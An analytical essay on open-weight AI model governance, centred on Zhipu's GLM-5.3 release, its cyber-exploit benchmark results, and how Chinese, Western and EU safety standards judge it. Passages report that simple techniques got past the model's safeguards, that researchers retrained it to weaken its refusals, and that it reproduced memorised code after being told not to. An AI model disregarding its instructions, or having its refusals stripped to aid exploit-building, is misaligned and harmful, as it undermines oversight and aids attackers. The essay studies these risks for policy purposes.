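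Other countries also want more than safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March as Japan's largest model and had some government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model is built on Qwen. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its first global dialogue on AI governance, held in July. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, according to Asia Society. A benchmark that ended open releases would therefore impose a loss that many governments hadn't agreed to either.

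China may also influence other countries' rules through its models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, who argues that countries using Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang is one scholar and doesn't speak for the government, but anyone who shares his hope can't consistently object on principle to foreign standards.

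### The same test for Mistral and xAI

France's Mistral and America's xAI also got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, and both scored lower overall than Zhipu or Alibaba. Their results help show how strong a conclusion each part of the sovereignty argument can support.

xAI can't complain about foreign rules, but it can say that its competitors inspired the index's criteria. Few people would accept that as a reason for xAI to skip tests for biological misuse, so it shouldn't excuse Zhipu either. Mistral can say that American practice is both foreign and a competitor's. But it has signed the EU Code, so it has to answer to European regulators for much the same things. What distinguishes Zhipu is that its own government hasn't required these tests. That explains why Zhipu may not have run them, but no Chinese rule stops it from doing so.

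All these companies fail on the same criteria, which answers the charge that graders mark Chinese developers down for being Chinese but doesn't prove that the criteria are fair. The four highest-scoring companies all belong to American groups, and criteria based on their practices would tend to favor them. The remedy is to check whether each indicator reduces the chance of catastrophe. Publishing a test for biological misuse clearly meets that standard, while giving credit for answering the institute's own survey is harder to justify.

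Unequal consequences would also be a form of bias. A bank that rejects GLM because Zhipu has published no biological tests should also reject an equally capable Mistral model with the same gap. If Mistral's model is much weaker, the bank can reasonably ask for less.

Some national differences do matter to buyers, mainly for data security. Samm Sacks, a China technology specialist, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, regardless of who made the model. This is sensible advice for preventing leaks, but running GLM on a server in Ohio doesn't stop an attacker from running another copy elsewhere.

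### What the safeguards cost

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power. According to a congressional commission that Cheung and Wang also cite, the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion.

Asia Society's contributors met people in Shanghai who argued that American chip restrictions undermine safety by leaving Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. But Beijing has caused some of the shortage itself. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, points out in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese regulators have stopped laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted.

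In the same conversation, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offers another explanation. Chinese laboratories have so many compliance duties that they don't add voluntary tests for frontier risks, whereas American ones had few duties and put a lot of energy into such tests. If he is right, replacing some content tests with tests for catastrophic misuse might improve safety more than extra chips would.

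British safety law wouldn't let Zhipu plead a small revenue. It does count the price of a measure, though, and scarce chips raise the price of any safeguard that uses a lot of computing power. Safeguards differ greatly in how much they use:

| Measure | Main cost | Indication of size |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Staff time | A few people for some months (assumed) |
| Publishing existing test results | Editing out hazardous detail | Very little |
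| Running a simulated cyberattack | Computing power and expert staff | $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2, on AISI's estimate |
| Classifiers on the developer's own service | Computing power for every conversation | 23.7% extra for Anthropic's first version |
| Monitoring during training | Computing power | About 20% extra at OpenAI |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Security staff, hardware and slower research | Depends on the attacker the developer has to stop |

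Ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack would thus cost about $460 in computing, so a shortage of chips can't explain why a developer hasn't run such a test. Hiring people who can design the tests and interpret the results costs far more. ByteDance's plan to recruit ten safety researchers gives a rough idea of the scale.

The classifier figure comes from research Anthropic published in early 2025. A year later the company reported a new design that used about a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline it was compared with. Developers that wait can therefore get the same protection for less money, so cost becomes a weaker excuse each year. Classifier costs also depend on the number of customers, so small companies pay less. A testing team costs about the same however many customers there are, which is harder on small developers, but they could jointly fund a common set of tests.

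### Two worked examples

Suppose a year of biological and cyber testing costs Zhipu $4 million for ten specialists, outside evaluators and computing time. Suppose also that a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, and that the proportion factor is 3, so Zhipu must pay up to three times the value of the harm it expects to prevent. On these assumptions, it owes the testing if this lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 7,500:

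$$\frac{\$10\text{ billion}}{7{,}500}\times 3=\$4\text{ million}$$

If an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage, testing would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of one by 1 in 750,000. Nobody knows how much testing would actually reduce that chance, and it helps only if Zhipu acts on the results. But to justify refusing, Zhipu would have to argue that the reduction is smaller than this, which is hard to do without running the tests.

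The case for requiring classifiers is less clear. Suppose Zhipu spends $200 million a year on computing to serve its customers. Classifiers that added 23.7% to that spending would cost $47.4 million a year. If Zhipu kept its weights private and the classifiers lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 1 in 500, they would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year. Their cost would be less than three times that amount, or $60 million, so Zhipu would have to install them. If a chip shortage doubled the price of computing, they would cost $94.8 million and Zhipu wouldn't have to install them. A shortage of computing power can therefore justify leaving out an expensive safeguard.

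Now suppose that Zhipu publishes the weights and nine in ten attackers switch to downloaded copies. The classifiers would then lower the chance by only 1 in 5,000 and prevent $2 million of expected harm. Zhipu would owe at most $6 million, far less than the $47.4 million bill. (It would still owe classifiers that added only 1%, because they would cost $2 million.)

So publishing the weights would free Zhipu from an expensive safeguard while making the model more dangerous. A benchmark that covered only the classifiers would reward Zhipu for this, so it has to cover the decision to publish as well.

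### Safeguards that survive a download

For an open-weight model, the benchmark should start with different measures. The developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, release a less capable version, or wait until defenders have had time to fix the flaws the model can find. The developer should then retrain the model as an attacker would, and test the result. OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, training one to be as good as possible at biological and cyber tasks. It judged that the resulting model stayed below its High threshold.

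If the retrained model still crosses a threshold, the developer should keep the weights private. It can't cite a lack of computing power as a reason not to, because keeping them private takes almost none. It would have to pay to protect the weights from theft, and might need classifiers on its own service.

The larger sacrifice is commercial. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but that DeepSeek's success with open weights changed its leaders' minds. He said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API", meaning access through the company's servers. Asia Society adds that text models earn little inside China, so developers depend on foreign demand. Withholding weights would probably cost Zhipu more than it costs Anthropic.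 Still, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and Alibaba holds back some of its best models, so a Chinese developer can survive without releasing the weights of every model.

The British test counts only the company's own sacrifice, so it also seems to leave out what others lose, such as a clinic in Kenya when a free model disappears. A benchmark for open weights should count that loss, along with the harm to people who never use the model.

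A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little. He argued that most people lack the computing power to run such a large model at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States already has stronger models. He may be right about attacks that need thousands of copies running at once, but someone seeking help with a pathogen needs only one, and can rent the hardware or use another company's hosted copy. His argument also covers only threats to China.

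### How Beijing weighs openness

Chinese policy has favoured open weights for several reasons. Cheung and Wang explain that developers around the world improve the published models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to the models directly. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. The American controls of June 2026 made the fear of being cut off much easier to understand.

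Many Chinese scholars nevertheless want limits. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Ordinary open-source technology would need only a filing, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not open-source technology central to national security. Huang Li goes further and would bar developers from publishing any weights that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Huang's proposal, which comes from research backed by a major Chinese state fund, is very close to what the Western benchmark implies.

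In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* similarly recommends stricter conditions for more capable open models. Tiers therefore aren't unique to either side, though people may disagree about where each tier should begin.

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities" and keep AI under human control.

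The draft would require a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ computing operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) (MOFCOM is the commerce ministry) finds that no released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October. The largest used about a fifth as much.
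- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, but none from DeepSeek or Zhipu.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

None of these conditions measures whether a model is dangerous. The third could even catch a model because it was unusually safe.

The draft's outright bans come closer to a safeguard benchmark. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that they would cover AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping test environments and copying itself. Unlike the content-control rules, the draft sets technical benchmarks for these abilities and a consequence for reaching them. But it controls exports, so it wouldn't by itself require developers to test models they use only in China. According to the ministry's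 published answers, the draft would also ban exports of some pathogen technology, but none of the prohibited AI items that Colville lists covers a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

The proposal is fairly permissive toward open weights. The ministry says that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which it describes as almost immediate, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and other online services. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) described the controls in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

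The licence requirement would still give officials a way to slow or stop a release later. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the controls make more sense as leverage than as safety rules alone, since they also cover chip designs and large computing clusters, which it says carry no misuse risk. The controls also let foreigners use Chinese services while restricting transfers of the weights that would make them independent of those services. Officials could want both leverage and safety. If Beijing kept a dangerous model at home, its motive would matter little to a grader, because foreign attackers could not get the model either way. But officials seeking leverage might also approve a dangerous release that served China's interests.

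Exporters have had to register covered transfers since 16 October, but the licences and bans weren't in force when the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reviewed the draft on 17 November, two days after the public consultation closed. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for technology already in the public domain gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. That gives them an incentive to spend less time on safety tests.

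## The three yardsticks applied to one release, GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and chose to wait before publishing the weights. The commerce ministry published its draft export rules two months later, so Zhipu was not rushing to release the model ahead of them. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, which CAISI dates to 16 June, and all the improvement came from further training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this training.

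Zhipu called the new ability "emergent", which is only partly right. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the surprise was how much better the model became at exploiting those flaws. A developer that rewards a model for finding flaws should probably expect it to get somewhat better at exploiting them too, and test for this during training.

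Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its protections. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company also limited the most sensitive exploit functions to vetted security partners. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that, on its own service, Zhipu screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Other customers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month.

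The weights followed at the end of August. According to a commentary from noze, the licence unusually requires a business with more than $10 billion in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, to pass a Zhipu security review before selling access to the model. Zhipu decides what the review covers, and smaller hosts don't need one.

### What the company's figures measure

Zhipu published these cyber results in the model card:

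| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 130 of 869 tasks | 39 | 247 | 293 |

Zhipu labels Anthropic's model "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while eWeek and others call it Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is small enough that chance could easily explain it. The lead is 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of the test's 1,507 tasks, and Zhipu ran GLM-5.3 through them only once.

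CyberGym also measures an early step in an attack. The model has to find a known flaw and confirm it by triggering an error, which is far short of breaking into a computer. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that when the benchmark's creators looked for new flaws, they got 759 crashes, from which human reviewers confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

On the two tests of building attacks, GLM-5.3 trailed both American models by a wide margin. Its ExploitBench score of 54.4% includes credit for partial progress, so it isn't the share of flaws that the model turned into complete attacks. Zhipu also pooled what the model had achieved across three revisions for each of the 41 tasks.

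### Tests of the released weights

Several outside groups have since tested GLM-5.3. The American estimate of a four-month lag comes from CAISI's 17 September assessment. In the same assessment, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks.

Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had announced in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed the full attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference of six could be due to chance.

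Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a commercial interest in making open weights look dangerous. But its result fits CAISI's estimate, since GLM-5.3 came out just over four months after Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no model to sell, also tested GLM-5.3 and reported on 30 October that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). That supports Zhipu's claim of a large jump.

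Irregular also ran the model through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

The evidence on safeguards is less encouraging. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past its protections. Help Net Security reports that in another set of Irregular's tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code after being told not to, and used it to reach correct answers. A developer would want to know this before giving the model wide permissions, although it falls far short of escaping human control.

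Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any ExploitBench target, which had suggested that fears about open-weight models were exaggerated. GLM-5.3 completed 50 attacks, which makes that argument much weaker. All these outside results came after Zhipu had published the weights.

### The release against each yardstick

The table takes the requirements as they stood in August 2026.

| Safeguard | Western leaders' practice | Chinese rules | EU Code of Practice | What Zhipu did | What is unknown |
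|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold stated in advance | Published thresholds, though Anthropic's no longer cover cyber | Nothing | Measurable levels that the company sets | Gave no threshold in the model card | Whether it had one internally |
| Dangerous-capability tests published | Results for chemical, biological and cyber risks | Nothing; the filing tests content | Tests for all four systemic risks, reported to the AI Office | Published three cyber benchmarks | Results for biology, loss of control and the two-week evaluation |
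| Outside testing | Some before release, often paid | Optional | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Worked with universities and security firms | Whether they tested the safeguards |
| Misuse filters | Classifiers that block dangerous requests | Filters and refusals for prohibited content | Safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and retraining | Screened requests and trained the model to refuse | How well the filters on its own service work |
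| Restricted access | Vetting for the most dangerous functions, with private weights | Nothing | Enough restriction to keep the risk acceptable | Vetted users of some functions, then published the weights | Who qualified and for which functions |
| Release decision with named criteria | Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | Pass marks for content | A reasoned finding that the remaining risk is acceptable | Evaluated for two weeks without publishing criteria | Which result would have stopped the release |
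| Monitoring after release | Watching accounts and updating filters | Monitoring the service and handling complaints | Monitoring the model and reporting serious incidents | Monitored its own service; reserved a review of the largest hosts | What people do with downloaded copies |

By the Chinese yardstick, Zhipu probably passed. This assumes it filed its public service and met the pass marks for content, since the model card gives no filing scores. The binding rules didn't require a cyber test or a delay, so Zhipu went further than it had to. Its screening and vetted access also fit TC260's non-binding advice on tracing how customers use a system and preventing abuse.

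By the Western yardstick, Zhipu met part of the standard for two weeks and then fell well short. Its filters and vetted access resembled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company plans to publish the weights of its most capable hacking models two weeks later. GLM-5.3's hacking ability would not have triggered any safeguards under Anthropic's written policy alone, because Anthropic had removed cyber from its thresholds. In practice, however, Anthropic restricted a model of about the same ability.

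Nobody outside Zhipu knows whether its evaluation of GLM-5.3, which it announced because of the cyber results, also covered biology. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's biological tasks. A Western developer with that result would be expected to test the new model for biological misuse and report its findings.

The verdict under the EU Code is harder to reach because a company can meet many of the Code's requirements in private. Zhipu could have given the AI Office a full report without telling anyone else. It hasn't signed the Code, though, and the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk may not apply. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters, so on the usual estimate it would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold:

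$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 40\text{ billion}} \approx 42\text{ trillion}$$

The later reinforcement learning would add to the total, and the Commission could designate the model regardless of the total. The Commission's enforcement powers began 12 days before the launch.

If we use the Code only as a yardstick, Zhipu seems to fail on the published evidence. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals while it kept most of its normal abilities. Under the Code, safeguards should survive that kind of change. To pass without such safeguards, Zhipu would need better evidence that the model is safe than three benchmarks on which it did well at hacking.

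All three yardsticks call for misuse filters and monitoring, the safeguards on which Zhipu did the most. These safeguards stop working when someone downloads the model. The yardsticks differ most on the decision to publish the model, which the Chinese rules did not cover in August and the other two would have required Zhipu to justify.

DeepSeek's policy, published in December, suggests that this requirement isn't only Western. GLM-5.3 was stronger at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, so under that policy it would have been at least an L2 and needed the ethics committee's approval. Judged on CyberGym alone, it had reached the frontier and would have been an L3, with the weights private by default. On ExploitBench it was clearly still behind, so a company could change the rating by choosing a different test.

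### What a two-week delay achieves

A delay before publication can give the developer time to find problems and everyone else time to fix vulnerable software. Two weeks is reasonable for some testing. It might have let Zhipu discover, for example, that a filter failed in Chinese or that the model readily attacked targets it had been told to avoid.

The testing could protect the public only if Zhipu was prepared to act on a bad result. Yet at the launch, with additional safety evaluation still to be done, the company gave an approximate release date for the weights, which TechNode reported as two weeks later. Zhipu may have been willing to cancel the release, but it never said what would make it do so, and the announcement alone doesn't show whether it intended to publish regardless.

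Better refusals would also have done little good once people could download the model. Retraining it to be worse at building exploits might have helped, but the released model was still very good at building them, so any such retraining evidently had limited effect.

Two weeks was very little time for defenders. By the launch, Zhipu's models and its partners had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, but only 53 were public, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Zhipu kept the other 2,383 secret while it notified the projects. Maintainers would have had to fix about 170 a day to finish in two weeks, and users would then have had to install the updates.

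Zhipu hasn't said how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 found had been fixed when it published the weights. This matters because the model can probably find them again for an attacker. The release was less reckless than the original count suggests if maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws, but if they had barely started, Zhipu gave attackers a tool for finding flaws that it knew were still open.

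The wait also did little to extend defenders' existing lead. GLM-5.3 appeared 129 days after Mythos Preview, and holding back the weights added another 14 days, or about 11%. The delay was apparently the first of its kind in China, so it may have mattered more as a precedent, and the next one could last longer.

Zhipu could have tied the release to events instead of a date, so the public would have known what it was waiting for. It could have waited until maintainers had fixed the 1,097 flaws it rated medium or high in severity, and until an outside evaluator had retrained the model to remove its refusals and tested the result. Some projects might never fix their flaws, so the first condition would need a time limit.

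### The defensive case for open weights

Zhipu responds that restricting such models leaves too many defenders without help. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X, according to Axios. "It must also have an open shield." Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu argues small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control those tools.

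This is a strong argument. Much of the world's software depends on volunteers who can't afford a security team, and Zhipu launched a programme to scan their code for bugs. Hugging Face had already relied on GLM-5.2 after its systems were broken into. An open-weight model also lets defenders examine private code without sending it to a company abroad. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release, accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

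But many of these benefits don't require public weights. Zhipu can scan an open-source project on its own servers. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Zhipu found the 2,436 flaws before releasing the model's weights, working with partners that included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. That is good evidence for giving defenders access, but much weaker evidence for giving it to everyone. Public weights do make a real difference for defenders who can't get approved or can't send their code to outside servers.

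Zhipu also weakened its case by later taking down its public ledger of flaws. At launch, it had acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once it released the weights.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He had a commercial reason to say so, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. But in the week of the launch, researchers at the security firm Dream reported that attackers had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attackers couldn't have been running downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, so the case shows only that some attackers already use open tools.

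### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar choice in April with a model of roughly equal skill. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access so that they could find and fix flaws first. The defenders have found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

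Both companies gave selected defenders early access. But Zhipu sold access to its model from the first day, with some functions restricted, and published the weights two weeks later. Anthropic kept the weights private, so it can still withdraw a customer's access or add a filter if it discovers a new danger. Zhipu can do that only for people who use its own service.

The comparison doesn't entirely favour Anthropic. Anthropic chose who counted as a trusted defender, and Chinese officials who wanted access didn't get it. A hospital in Chengdu gains from Glasswing only if it runs software that the chosen partners have checked and repaired. If its own systems have other flaws, GLM-5.3 may be the best tool it can get.

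GLM-5.3 was somewhat less dangerous in late August than the same weights would have been in April. Mythos Preview was the first model of its kind, by Anthropic's account, so releasing it widely in April would have given attackers something new. By late August, defenders had had almost five months to prepare, and more capable American models existed. But the public versions of those models run with their safeguards on, as CAISI notes, so an attacker may get more from an unrestricted GLM-5.3 than from a stronger model that blocks the request.

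### GLM-5.3-Flash

While Zhipu was still holding back GLM-5.3, it released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, without delay. Users of the model platform OpenRouter had been trying an anonymous system called Ox Alpha. Zhipu confirmed that this was Flash and published its weights the same day, under a licence with almost no restrictions. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model.

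Zhipu didn't apply the two-week wait to the whole GLM-5.3 family, but that doesn't mean it skipped safety tests on Flash. It might have tested Flash during the anonymous trial and found it much less capable, as smaller models often are. A developer should be free to publish a weaker model sooner.

Later evidence suggests Flash deserved a careful look. Anthropic's researchers gave it public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, Kumari reports. One success with experts involved is weak evidence of how often Flash would succeed for an amateur, and the model didn't have to discover the flaws itself. But software that hasn't been updated still contains known flaws, and almost any attacker could afford $20.

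Zhipu published no threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether it treated Flash and GLM-5.3 differently because of their abilities or because it wanted Flash on the market sooner. With a published threshold, Zhipu could have shown that Flash fell below it and GLM-5.3 came too close.
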